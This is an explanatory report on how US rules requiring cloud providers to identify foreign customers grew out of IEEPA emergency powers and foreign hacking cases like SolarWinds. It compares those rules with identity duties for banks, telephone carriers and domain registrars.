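# The cybersecurity origins of customer identification rules for US cloud infrastructure

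## What rented cloud servers are and how US emergency rules are made

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. It directed the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American companies that rent out computers over the internet to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The aim was to make it harder for foreign hackers to work from American servers, and the order does not mention AI. In October 2023 President Joe Biden issued an order that used the same legal basis to direct Commerce to make those companies report foreign customers who rent computing power to train large AI models. Commerce published a draft regulation to carry out both orders in January 2024. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 but left the 2021 order in place.

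### Renting a server

A server is a computer that stays connected to the internet and responds to other machines by delivering web pages, storing files or passing on messages. Many organizations rent servers from a cloud provider instead of buying them. The relevant kind of rental here is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer pays for processing, storage or network capacity and runs software of its own choosing on it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes IaaS from two services in which the provider supplies more of the software. With software as a service, the customer uses a finished program such as webmail. With platform as a service, the customer brings its own program and the provider manages the operating system underneath. NIST defines all three as self-service, with "minimal management effort or service provider interaction",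 so a customer can rent without speaking to anyone at the provider.

To rent a server, a customer typically opens an account on the provider's website with a name, an email address and a password, then adds a payment card (some providers also take prepaid balances or cryptocurrency). The customer picks the size of the machine, the data center and the operating system from a menu. Within a minute or two, the provider's software sets up the machine and assigns it an internet protocol (IP) address, the number other computers use to reach it. The customer can then log in from anywhere in the world and use a computer in, say, Virginia. The provider charges by the hour or the month. When the customer deletes the machine, the provider frees the disk space and returns the address to its pool, and another customer may be using that address the same day.

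The cheapest product is usually a virtual private server. The provider splits one physical machine into several virtual computers and rents them out separately, so unrelated customers may share the same hardware without noticing. A dedicated or "bare-metal" server is a whole physical machine for a single customer, which costs more and lets the provider see less of what happens on it. Either can be "managed", where the provider handles some of the configuration or maintenance, or "unmanaged", where the provider only keeps the machine available. The definition in the White House's *Executive Order 13984* (2021) covers all of these, including free trials. It applies when the customer can run software "that is not predefined". This includes a bare virtual server but not webmail, and many business services fall somewhere in between. The law firm Steptoe warned clients that the definition could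 also cover information technology companies that are not cloud providers.

The provider then holds whatever the customer typed in, the payment details, and its own logs of when the customer logged in, from which IP addresses, and how much capacity the account used. This gives the provider substantial knowledge of a large company with a negotiated contract, but for someone who signed up online ten minutes ago, it may have only a working email address and a card number. The card number shows that a bank issued the card, but not that the person typing the number is its owner.

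### From an internet address to a name

Suppose a hospital's security staff find that stolen files were sent to a particular IP address. Anyone can use a public registry to look up which organization holds the block of addresses it belongs to. If the thief used a rented server, the registry usually lists only the provider. Only the provider's records connect the address to an account, and because providers reassign addresses among customers, the investigator also needs the exact time of the theft.

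To see those records, American investigators need legal process. How much they need depends on what they want, under the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, a provision that dates from 1986. A subpoena is a written demand that prosecutors can issue through a grand jury, and some agencies on their own authority, without first persuading a judge. It is enough for the basics: the customer's name and address, the times and lengths of sessions, the start date and type of service, any temporarily assigned network address, and the means of payment, down to the card or bank account number. For other records about the customer, investigators need a court order, and to get one they must offer specific facts giving reasonable grounds to believe that the records matter to an ongoing criminal investigation. For the contents of stored communications they generally want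 a search warrant, since a warrant lets them proceed without telling the customer. (For material on a rented machine the law also permits a subpoena or a court order with notice to the customer. Investigators can delay that notice, but a hacker is the last person they would choose to notify.)

Investigators can also ask a provider to preserve what it has for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they prepare the paperwork. The request cannot recover data that is already gone, such as a disk the customer wiped before the request arrived.

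These tools work against companies within reach of American courts. But some records are held abroad, for instance by a foreign reseller, a non-US person who holds an account with an American provider and sells the capacity to others. To get them, American authorities may have to use a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which one country's authorities gather evidence for another's. The Justice Department sends the request to its foreign counterpart, which passes it to local police or a local court. The answer often takes months, while a hacker can rent, use and delete a server in an afternoon. The United States has no such treaty with some countries.

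The disclosure law requires a provider to hand over the customer name it has, but doesn't require it to ask for a name or check that the name is real. Even with faster paperwork, an investigator who followed every step correctly could still end up with only a false name and a prepaid card.

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules attack that weakness. They are duties on a business to establish who its customers are before or while serving them. The business collects identifying details, checks them against something the customer did not simply make up, such as a passport or a commercial database, and keeps the results. Steptoe described the duties that Trump had in mind for cloud providers as "KYC-type". Under such duties an investigator would still need the subpoena, but the name that came back would have survived at least one check. (A hacker with a good scan of somebody else's passport might survive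 it too.)

### The emergency power behind the order

Trump issued the 2021 order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) rather than asking Congress for a new KYC law. IEEPA lets a president regulate dealings with foreign persons during a declared emergency.

Congress passed IEEPA to rein in the less restricted powers that presidents held under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. That act had given presidents control over commerce with wartime enemies, and in the 1930s Congress extended it to peacetime emergencies. Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024) recount in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* that presidents then used it domestically. Franklin Roosevelt used it to regulate banks in 1933 and consumer credit in 1941. In the 1970s, a Senate committee found that the United States had technically been in a state of emergency since March 1933.

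The replacement law is narrower. Under the U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* chapter, a president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or in substantial part from outside the United States. The president may then investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The president may use these powers only against the declared threat, and must make a new declaration to use them against a new one.

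The House Committee on International Relations (1977) wanted authority "clearly limited to the regulation of international economic transactions", with no power over purely domestic ones. In a footnote to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Regan v. Wald* (1984), Justice William Rehnquist listed the regulation of purely domestic transactions among the powers that Congress had left out of IEEPA.

This is why the 2021 order concerns foreign customers. When a company in Ohio rents a server from an American provider for its own use, the deal is domestic and IEEPA gives the president no authority over it. The government presumably reasons that if a customer in another country rents the same server, a foreign national acquires an interest in property under American jurisdiction. The order counts anyone located in the United States as a US person, whatever their citizenship. The distinction between US and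 foreign customers is awkward to apply because a provider cannot know which customers are foreign until it has asked all of them for information.

The most useful part of IEEPA for an identity rule is the president's power to require "any person" to keep full records of the transactions that the act covers and to produce them on demand. Trump cited this record-keeping power in the preamble of the 2021 order. IEEPA also has an exemption that bars a president from regulating the import or export of "information or informational materials", such as publications and films. A provider could try to argue that the exemption covers a server full of web pages. The argument looks weak against a rule that only requires the provider to identify who is paying for the server, and stronger against a ban on serving a particular customer.

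In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026). The majority considered the act's other powers different in kind from taxation and described them as fit for "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". An American provider that rents servers to customers abroad fits the second half of that phrase fairly well. The passage is encouraging for the government, but it does not settle whether the act authorizes record-keeping rules, because the Court was not ruling on them.

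President Barack Obama declared the emergency behind the 2021 order in the White House's *Executive Order 13694* (2015), dated 1 April 2015. It concerns malicious cyber-enabled activities that come from abroad or that people abroad direct. The 2021 order defines such activities as unauthorized acts that compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems or data. Obama's order let the Treasury freeze the American property of people it found responsible for, among other things, attacks on critical infrastructure or the theft of trade secrets, but the Treasury had to know who those people were to use this power.

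Later orders added to this one without declaring a new emergency. In December 2016, Obama extended the property freeze to people who tamper with election information (Federal Register, 2016). Trump's 2021 order and the relevant part of Biden's 2023 AI order were also additions. IEEPA powers can be used only against the declared threat, so a rule about AI training issued under this emergency had to relate to foreign hacking.

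An emergency lapses on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice continuing it within the 90 days before. Presidents have continued this one ever since, most recently in the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026). The House committee had expected emergencies to be "rare and brief". Casey and colleagues counted 69 declarations under IEEPA by January 2024, with 39 still in effect, the oldest from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979. Some experts they cite regard the yearly renewal as a formality. Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution.

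### From an order to a binding rule

An executive order of this kind is an instruction from the president to executive branch officials. To turn it into a duty for companies, the agency has to make a regulation, normally by following the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (Office of the Federal Register, 2013) describes the following stages.

1. The president or Congress tells an agency to act, or the agency decides to act on powers it already has.
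2. The agency may publish an advance notice of proposed rulemaking. This is a request for information and opinions before it has drafted anything, and many rules skip it.
3. The agency drafts a proposed rule. If the rule is significant, because of its cost or the policy questions it raises, the draft goes first to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office that weighs costs and benefits.
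4. The agency publishes the proposed rule, usually with its full text, and anyone may comment. Thirty to 60 days is common.
5. The agency works through the comments. It may change the rule, propose it again or drop it. The comments are not votes, and the agency has to decide on the evidence and arguments in the record.
6. After a second White House review, the agency publishes the final rule, which as a rule takes effect no sooner than 30 days later (60 for the weightiest).

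Only a final rule binds a company. A provider that changed nothing in response to the 2021 order broke no rule, and neither does one that ignores an advance notice or a proposed rule. Many providers choose to prepare early, since a proposed rule is a fair guide to what may come.

An agency with good cause, such as an urgent danger to the public, can issue an interim final rule that takes effect immediately and take comments afterward. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Rulemaking Process* notes a separate exception to the notice-and-comment requirement for rules on foreign affairs. Trump chose the longer process for the identity rule, telling the Commerce Department to propose it "for notice and comment".

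Ordinary rulemaking is slow even when nothing goes wrong. Each White House review generally takes up to 90 days, according to the Harvard environmental and energy law program's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025), and a standing executive order recommends at least 60 days for comments. Two full reviews, one comment period and the 30-day wait add up to nine months, not counting time to draft the rule or read the comments. Some rules take far longer. The Congressional Research Service cites an advisory committee's estimate that workplace safety standards took ten years on average.

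Outsiders also could do little to hurry Commerce. Courts can compel an agency to take unreasonably delayed action, but Trump's order contains the usual clause denying anyone a right to enforce it in court. The order also gave Commerce 180 days to propose the rules but set no deadline for finishing them.

Violating a final rule could bring a civil penalty under IEEPA of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The $250,000 figure dates from 2007, and the government has since raised it for inflation. For willful violations, the maximum is a fine of $1 million and, for individuals, 20 years in prison.

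## Identity checks for bank, telephone and domain-name customers

American banks have had to verify new customers' identities since 2003. Companies that sell domain names accepted a lighter duty in a 2013 contract. American telephone companies were given a vaguer duty in December 2020, about three weeks before Trump signed the 2021 order. Like cloud providers, all of these businesses have customers who may be lying about who they are or buying for somebody else.

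### Banks

Congress passed the PATRIOT Act in October 2001, after the attacks of 11 September. Section 326 required the Treasury to set minimum standards for identifying people who open accounts at financial institutions. An institution must verify the person's identity as far as is reasonable and practicable, keep records of the information it used, and check the name against government lists of known or suspected terrorists. The Treasury and the bank regulators wrote the detailed rule. Banks had to follow it for every account they opened from 1 October 2003, according to the FDIC, the federal agency that insures bank deposits.

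The rule requires each bank to have a customer identification program (CIP), meaning written procedures for collecting, verifying and storing customers' identifying information. The current text, *Customer identification program requirements for banks* in the eCFR, requires the bank to collect a name, a date of birth, a street address and an identification number before it opens an account. Americans give a taxpayer number. Foreigners can instead give the number of a passport or of another government document that shows nationality or residence and has a photograph or similar safeguard. For its address, a company gives a physical location, such as its main office.

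Anyone can type in such details, so the bank must also verify the customer's identity within a reasonable time after the account opens. It can do this with documents, such as an unexpired passport for a person or articles of incorporation for a company. It can also compare the customer's details with a credit bureau's file or a public database, or ask another bank for a reference. These checks without documents suit a business that never meets its customers. But they probably work best on people with long American credit and public records, and the 2021 order concerns foreign customers, who are less likely to have them.

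The bank's procedures must let it form a "reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer", so a bank fooled by a good forgery has not necessarily broken the rule. Each bank bases its checks on its own assessment of risk, which takes into account the kinds of account it offers, how people open them, and its size, location and customers. A small-town bank that sees customers in person can therefore check identity differently from one that operates only online. Under the FDIC's guidance for examiners (2024), minor weaknesses and technical violations do not by themselves make a program inadequate.

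The bank also needs procedures for customers who fail the checks. These should cover when to refuse an account, what a customer may do with an account while the bank is still checking, when to close it, and when to file a suspicious activity report with the government. The bank keeps the customer's identifying details for five years after the account closes, and its records of how it verified them for five years after making those records. The rule requires only a description of any document the bank relied on, including its type, number and place of issue, so the bank does not have to store a scan of a customer's passport.

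A criminal can also open an account in a company's name. The original rule required banks to look at the individuals behind a company only when they could not verify the company itself and their own risk assessment called for it. According to Mayer Brown's *Department of Commerce Seeks Comment on Proposed CIP Requirement* (2024), a law firm's briefing for cloud companies, the rules since 2016 have also required banks to collect the identities of a company's beneficial owners, the individuals who ultimately own or control it.

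A bank may rely on another financial institution to check a customer's identity if doing so is reasonable in the circumstances. The other institution must have its own anti-money-laundering duties and a federal regulator, and it must certify every year, under contract, that it is carrying out its anti-money-laundering program. A foreign reseller of server space has no such regulator, so this part of the bank rule is of little help for resellers of that kind.

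In June 2026 FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, and four federal bank regulators proposed extending CIPs to companies that issue payment stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. A 2025 law, the GENIUS Act, requires such programs. *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026) describes the proposed duties as comparable to those of banks. The agencies proposed to count as customers only those who deal directly with the issuer. Issuers mostly sell tokens to a small number of large firms, such as digital-asset exchanges, which resell them to the public, and the tokens then change hands without the issuer's involvement. The agencies thought that identifying every later holder would be nearly impossible and that requiring it could cripple the industry.

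An issuer selling to an exchange is much like a cloud provider selling to a reseller, and the agencies would require the issuer to identify only the first buyer. That limit was easier for them to adopt because many exchanges have some anti-money-laundering duties of their own. The law firm Troutman expects a final rule in 2027, covering roughly 50 issuers at first, with compliance due 12 months later. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the five agencies, completed a broader stablecoin rule in October 2026 but left anti-money-laundering duties to a separate rulemaking (*OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework*, 2026).

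### Telephone companies

Telephone fraud costs Americans an estimated $850 million a year. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses this figure to justify its rules against illegal robocalls, which are automated calls that usually play a recording. The caller often displays a false number. The terminating provider, which delivers the call to the victim's phone, cannot easily tell who is calling because the call may have passed through several other companies. An originating provider serves the caller, and intermediate providers carry the call onward. When a call comes from abroad, the first American company to receive it and pass it on is called a gateway provider.

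The FCC began with originating providers, the companies closest to the caller. Since December 2020 they have had to take "affirmative, effective measures" to stop new and renewing customers from making illegal calls, and those measures must include knowing their customers. The FCC did not specify what providers must ask customers, and it let them comply in various ways so long as their measures actually restricted illegal traffic. The bank rule, by contrast, lists steps that a bank must take, and a bank can comply by completing them even if they catch no one.

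A company told to check its customers effectively, but not which checks to make, may do very little until the regulator takes action. In 2024 the FCC accused one provider, Lingo Telecom, of vouching for calls with false numbers after failing to use reasonable know-your-customer procedures. In the settlement, Lingo agreed to collect business customers' legal names, incorporation records, physical addresses and many other details, with supporting records for most of them. The terms bound only Lingo, though other companies could read them as a hint of what the FCC expected.

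Under a technical system called STIR/SHAKEN, the provider that puts a call onto the network vouches for it by attaching a digital signature and a grade of A, B or C. The grade indicates how well the provider knows the customer and the customer's right to use the displayed number. Companies that handle the call later can check that nobody has altered the signature, but they have to take the grade on trust. The grades have not been reliable. According to a comment quoted in the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), 89.4% of calls from the ten most prolific sources of robocalls had an A grade.

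In 2022 the FCC required gateway providers to check the foreign companies that handed them calls, and in 2023 it extended the duty to every voice provider. The current rule requires each provider to take "reasonable and effective steps" to ensure that any company sending it calls directly, whether foreign or domestic, is not using it to carry a high volume of illegal traffic. The FCC calls this knowing the upstream provider, where "upstream" means nearer to the caller.

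A foreign company might pass a scam call to an American gateway, which sends it through one intermediate carrier to a phone in Ohio. The gateway, the intermediate carrier and the company that serves the phone must each know the company that passed them the call, but none of them has to identify the scammer, who is several contracts away. American regulators may be unable in practice to control the foreign company, but they can regulate the gateway, which can refuse that company's calls.

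Telephone providers must describe their precautions in the FCC's public Robocall Mitigation Database, and other providers may accept calls only from companies with a filing there. A company that drops out of the database can therefore no longer send calls to the other providers. The industry also runs a service that traces suspicious calls back from company to company, which works only if each company responds.

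On 30 April 2026 the FCC proposed to replace much of this flexibility with specific requirements. *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026) seeks comment on making originating providers collect a name, a physical address, a government-issued identification number and a second telephone number before they give anyone service. High-volume customers would also have to state what the service is for and, where relevant, the internet protocol addresses their calls will come from. Providers would check the information against records such as copies of identity documents and keep it for four years after the customer leaves. The FCC also lists warning signs that call for a closer look, including a virtual office given as a street address and payment in cryptocurrency, both of which a cloud provider would recognize.

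The proposed base penalty is $2,500 for each call, so a provider that carelessly signed up a customer who made 100,000 illegal calls could face $250 million in penalties. The FCC also rejected an industry request to let one provider rely on checks that another had already done. It feared that this would create a loophole, and thought the arrangement might be as hard to comply with as the checks themselves.

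The second proposal, adopted on 20 May, would have each provider collect much more about the companies that send it calls, including incorporation records, bank details, owners of 10% or more, copies of identity documents for owners and managers, and any investigations in the past five years. The provider would then verify the information, monitor the traffic and act on what it found. The FCC accepts that this is stricter than its plan for ordinary customers, but reasons that there are far fewer companies to check. The country has about 471 million retail telephone connections but only 10,872 providers in the database, and each provider deals directly with a small fraction of the others. The problem may be concentrated in fewer companies still, since the conferencing company ZipDX found that 45 carriers accounted for 90% of the problematic calls it analyzed.

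Resellers, including companies that sell mobile service over another company's network, would themselves count as providers, so a firm that owns no equipment would still have the upstream duty. The FCC still described this definition as a proposal in July 2026.

In November 2026, the FCC finished a related rule on who may obtain American telephone numbers directly. Internet calling companies, including those already authorized, will first need new national-security certifications, according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*. Phillips (2026) reported in *Fed up with robocalls?* that the vote also barred several Chinese telecom firms from direct access. The FCC's aims included preventing Chinese cyber espionage as well as scam calls.

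Many other countries require identity checks for SIM cards, the chips that connect phones to a mobile network. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, counted more than 150 governments with mandatory SIM registration by 2021. Typically the buyer shows an identity document at a shop, and the operator records the details before it activates the card. Pakistan also takes fingerprints and compares them with a national database. In 2015 Nigeria's regulator fined the operator MTN the equivalent of $5.2 billion for leaving about five million improperly registered cards active, though it later accepted much less. The United States has no SIM registration law. In its April 2026 proposal, the FCC asked what information, if any, mobile companies obtain from people who buy prepaid SIM cards.

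### Domain names

A domain name is a readable internet address such as example.com. Hackers use domain names for imitation login pages and for servers that send instructions to infected machines, so registration records are another possible way for investigators to identify them. A customer buys a domain name from a registrar, which enters it in the database of the registry that runs the ending, such as .com. The registrar's duties come mainly from its contract with the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California nonprofit that coordinates the domain name system and accredits registrars for .com and most other endings not assigned to a country.

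Under ICANN's 2013 Registrar Accreditation Agreement, the registrar collects the customer's name, postal address, email address and telephone number. Within 15 days it must check that the entries are complete and in a plausible format, and verify either the email address or the telephone number, usually by sending a code or link. If the customer does not respond, the registrar must verify the details manually or suspend the domain. It does not have to ask for an identity document, so a customer can pass with a false name and postal address if the email address or telephone number works. If someone reports false details, the registrar must investigate, and a customer who supplied them deliberately can lose the domain.

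Many registrars sell through resellers, such as web designers who register a domain for each client. The registrar must have a contract with the reseller, but ICANN has none. The registrar stays responsible to ICANN for any work it leaves to the reseller.

Until 2018, anyone could look up most of these details in a public directory called WHOIS. The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, took effect on 25 May 2018 and made it risky to publish the names and home addresses of private individuals. That month ICANN adopted emergency terms under which registrars removed names, street addresses, email addresses and telephone numbers from public view. The terms allowed registrars to do this for customers anywhere in the world, and many did. A permanent policy replaced them in August 2025. Registrars still hold the information, but investigators must now request it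 and give a reason. It also became harder for outsiders to check the information's accuracy, and ICANN suspended a program that had sampled public records for errors.

In December 2022 the EU adopted NIS2, a cybersecurity directive. Article 28 requires member states to make registries and registrars keep accurate and complete registration data, including the customer's name, email address and telephone number. These companies must also publish their procedures for verifying the data, publish any data that is not personal, such as a company's name, and answer justified requests for the rest within 72 hours. The preamble recommends verifying at least one means of contact, which is about what ICANN already required.

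NIS2's duty to verify customers applies directly to more kinds of companies than ICANN's contract does, because its definition of a registration service includes resellers and the privacy services that register domains in their own names for clients. Foreign companies that offer these services in the EU must appoint a representative there. Member states had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law, and many were late. NIS2 also regulates the security of cloud providers, but Article 28 does not require them to verify their customers.

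### Comparison with the cloud rule

| Customers | Who verifies | What they check | How the duty reaches resellers or other intermediaries | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US banks | The bank that opens the account | Identity, through documents or independent records | The bank may rely only on another regulated financial institution | Federal bank regulators and the Treasury |
| US telephone companies | The caller's provider, and each later provider for the one before it | Left to the company; the FCC proposed specific data in 2026 | Each provider must know the one that sends it calls | FCC |
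| Mobile users in many other countries | The mobile operator, often through a shop | Usually an identity document, sometimes fingerprints | The operator typically answers for its shops | National telecom regulators |
| Domains under ICANN contracts | The registrar | A working email address or telephone number | The registrar answers for its resellers | ICANN, by contract |
| Domains under NIS2 | Registries, registrars and resellers | Accuracy of the data, with at least one contact verified | The law covers resellers directly | National authorities |

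Of these rules, only the bank rule has a documented influence on later proposals. The FCC's April 2026 proposal summarizes Section 326 and the Treasury's rule at length, and calls bank-style data collection "a good model" for telephone companies. The American Bankers Association wrote in to support the idea. The stablecoin proposal rests on the same statute and follows the bank rule closely.

For cloud servers the link is strong but less explicit. Trump did not list Section 326 among the legal powers behind the 2021 order. The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), the first request for comments on the order, has a set of questions on "customer due diligence", a banking term. In one of them Commerce floats a short list of minimum checks combined with procedures that each provider designs around its own risks. That is how the bank rule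 works, though Commerce does not name it in those questions. The draft regulation of 2024 uses the banks' term "customer identification program" and their "reasonable belief" standard, while asking for records for two years after an account closes instead of five. Mayer Brown sets the two rules side by side and doubts that intricate procedures can move wholesale from one industry to another. (The 2021 order's separate power to bar particular countries and persons resembles another part of the PATRIOT Act, Section 311.)

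The telephone and domain-name rules are only parallels, and Commerce mentions neither in its 2021 questions about identity. Commerce does ask whether cloud providers know the true users behind their resellers, and how much work it would take to trace them. The FCC's upstream rule fits that problem better than anything in the bank rule, but the FCC created it in 2022, the year after Trump's order.

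## Foreign hackers on American servers and the intelligence gap

In the 2021 order to the Department of Commerce, Trump wrote that foreign hackers use rented American servers, then move to new ones and destroy the evidence before officials can get information through legal process. A White House letter to Congress gave the same explanation almost word for word.

### Why hackers rent servers in the United States

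Suppose a hacker in Moscow has stolen an employee's password at a company in Ohio. If the hacker logs in directly, the company's records show a connection from Russia, which many companies would block or investigate. If the hacker goes through a rented server in Virginia, the company sees an American address that belongs to a well-known cloud provider. The company may well use the same provider for its own website or payroll, so it can't block all of the provider's addresses.

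The server also helps hide the hacker from investigators, since the provider's login records may lead only to another rented server. Hackers can link several servers in this way, take them down after use and start again with a different provider, all within hours, according to *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023). The report is by the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a group of industry executives.

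According to the committee, a hacker can get a server by renting one as an ordinary customer, renting one with a stolen card or identity, or breaking into a legitimate customer's account. An identity check can only help with the first two, because in the third case the provider may know exactly who its customer is, but that customer is also a victim of the hacker.

### Surveillance inside the United States

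A server in Virginia also falls under stricter surveillance rules than one in Moscow. The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign intelligence from communications, and US Cyber Command carries out military operations on computer networks. General Paul Nakasone led both in 2021. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) handles most surveillance and investigation of foreign hackers inside the country. According to Nextgov's *No Domestic Surveillance Authorities Needed, NSA Director Reiterates* (2021), the NSA and Cyber Command could not conduct domestic surveillance, and the FBI needed warrants to do so.

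The law allows agencies to monitor foreign hackers on American servers in some cases. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), the government normally needs an order from a special court to wiretap someone in the United States for foreign intelligence. It must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that the target is using, or about to use, the account or machine in question. A hacker on the Russian government's payroll would qualify as an agent, but that is hard to show when the government has only the address of a server in Virginia.

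Congress loosened the rule for foreigners abroad in 2008. Under Section 702 of the act, as it stood in 2021, the NSA could collect their communications with the compelled help of American companies, and the court approved general procedures instead of each target. Eligibility depended on the person's location, so a Russian government hacker in Moscow remained a lawful target while using a server in Virginia. But the NSA first had to connect the server to someone abroad. It also could not deliberately collect a communication if it knew that the sender and all the intended recipients were in the United States. Traffic between a server in Virginia and a company in Ohio looks domestic until someone works out who is using the server.

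The law allows faster surveillance in some cases. In an emergency, the attorney general can approve surveillance first and apply to the court within seven days. A company with an intruder in its network can also let investigators monitor the intruder there without a court order. A cloud provider generally can't give this permission for a hacker who rents one of its servers, because a known paying customer is not a trespasser under the federal wiretap law.

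All these rules apply to monitoring traffic. Investigators need only a subpoena to learn the name on an account. Officials in 2021 often discussed the problems of monitoring traffic and identifying customers together, but an identity rule would not make a wiretap order quicker to get. At most, a reliable name and address could help the government show that the person using a server is foreign.

### Botnets and the 2018 report

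A botnet is a group of computers that a hacker has infected and controls together, usually without their owners' knowledge. Many are home routers, cameras or old PCs. The hacker can use them to send spam or to flood a website with so much traffic that it stops working.

The infected machines periodically contact a command-and-control server to report in and get instructions. The server has to be online whenever a machine contacts it, so a rented one is more practical than a home computer, which the owner may switch off. But a provider that shuts the server down can cut the operator off from the whole botnet. Operators therefore keep spares and route traffic through other servers, so an investigator who seizes the first server finds only the address of the next. The network company Lumen describes traffic in the DanaBot botnet passing through two or three layers of servers before it reaches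 the one where the operator works.

In May 2017 Trump told the Commerce and Homeland Security departments to look for ways of "dramatically reducing" botnet attacks. They held workshops, asked twice for public comments and had the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC) conduct an inquiry, according to the Department of Commerce's *Enhancing the Resilience of the Internet and Communications Ecosystem Against Botnets* (2018). Forty-nine organizations and individuals commented on their draft, according to *Highly Anticipated Botnet Report Finally Released*, a summary from the law firm Wiley.

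The final report came out on 30 May 2018 with five goals and 24 actions. The law firm Jones Day noted the report's conclusion that the problem was global and that many of the infected devices were outside the United States. The departments asked internet service providers to share information about threats faster, with one another and with the government. They also wanted the government to help infrastructure providers spread good practice in managing network traffic. The Department of Commerce described the actions as suggestions, so providers were not required to take them. The report focused more on detecting and stopping harmful traffic than on who had paid for the server it came from. Trump issued his order on customer identity less than three years later.

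### SolarWinds

In November 2020, staff at the security company FireEye noticed something odd in their own network. An intruder had stolen some of the tools FireEye used to test its clients' defenses. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, testified at the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021) that almost 100 people worked on the investigation. After they had exhausted every other lead, they were left with the earliest trace of the intruder, which was on a server running Orion, network management software made by the Texas company SolarWinds. They took apart an Orion update containing 3,500 executable files, which Mandia called "the last place you'd look for an intrusion," and found hidden code.

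The hackers had broken into SolarWinds's build process, the automated steps that turn programmers' code into a finished product. In October 2019 they inserted harmless code to test whether it would reach customers. Between March and June 2020, SolarWinds unknowingly sent out updates that contained a back door and carried the company's digital signature. Up to 18,000 customers installed them. The US government later attributed the operation to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

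FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) reports that the code first lay dormant for up to two weeks. It then looked up a web address that contained a coded version of the victim's domain name, so the hackers could tell whose network they had reached. They could reply with a signal to shut down or with the location of a command server. They followed up on only a small number of victims. Mandia cited a Microsoft estimate of about 60 organizations and a government estimate of about 100.

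The hackers used rented servers mainly at this second stage, once they were inside a victim's network. They stole passwords and digital keys so that they could log in as employees. FireEye found that they logged in from virtual private servers, mostly in the same country as the victim, and gave their machines names copied from the victim's own network. George Kurtz of the security company CrowdStrike told the senators that the hackers used different internet addresses for each victim, so if one victim warned others about an address, they would not find it in their own records.

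The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency for civilian cyber defense, also concluded that the hackers used rented servers for most of their communications to hide among legitimate users (*Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies, Critical Infrastructure*, 2020). Senator Richard Burr said at the hearing that Amazon, which had declined to testify, had hosted most of the secondary command servers and that all of those were inside the United States (CRN, *U.S. Senators*). Two days later, Amazon confirmed that the hackers had used its rented servers and those of several other providers (CRN, *AWS*). It said its own systems had not been infected and that the hackers had used its machines like any server "they could buy or use anywhere".

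Amazon had an obvious interest in saying so, but the technical record mostly supports it. The hackers got in through SolarWinds's updates and, in other cases that CISA investigated, by guessing passwords or using badly secured administrator accounts. The stolen keys would have worked from other machines too. Without rented servers, the hackers would have needed another way to hide where they were connecting from, such as hijacked routers.

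The disguise still mattered a great deal. Mandia said the only sign of the intrusion was somebody logging in as an employee, which was especially hard to notice when everyone was working from home during the pandemic. A sudden login from Russia would have stood out more. But a victim could see through the disguise without knowing who rented the server. FireEye showed that a victim could look, for example, for an employee who seemed to log in from two distant cities within an hour, or from a hosting company that no employee had reason to use.

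Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the senators that the company's engineers thought at least 1,000 people had worked on the attack. Microsoft could see the hackers only once they moved from a victim's own machines into Microsoft's cloud services. Smith, whose company sells those services, concluded that more organizations should move to the cloud.

The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security reported in April 2021 that the SVR often obtained its servers with false identities and cryptocurrency, frequently through resellers. This is probably the best public evidence that missing customer records were part of the problem. But neither Amazon nor the senators said at the time whose names were on the Amazon accounts or how the customers had paid, so it is unclear from their statements whether a passport check would have stopped these rentals or only made them more expensive.

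### The Exchange attacks and Nakasone's "blind spot"

On 2 March 2021, six weeks after Trump signed the order, Microsoft disclosed attacks on Exchange Server, email software that organizations run on their own machines. A group based in China, which Microsoft calls Hafnium, had used previously unknown flaws to get in, take control remotely and steal data. Fortune (2021) reported that Hafnium worked from leased virtual private servers in the United States, which helped it avoid detection. As with SolarWinds, the rented servers hid the hackers, but a software flaw let them in. Senator Jack Reed said that after Microsoft's announcement, several other hacking groups sponsored by the Chinese government rushed to attack thousands of Exchange servers before their owners could install the fix.

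Reed was speaking on 25 March at the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing *To Receive Testimony on United States Special Operations Command* (2021), which also covered Cyber Command. Nakasone testified there that foreign hackers no longer just launched attacks from abroad. They also used American infrastructure, "and there is a blind spot for us not being able to see them". He said they knew American law well enough to set up with an internet provider, do their work and take everything down "before a warrant can be issued". He described the problem as an inability to see all the dots rather than a failure to connect them.

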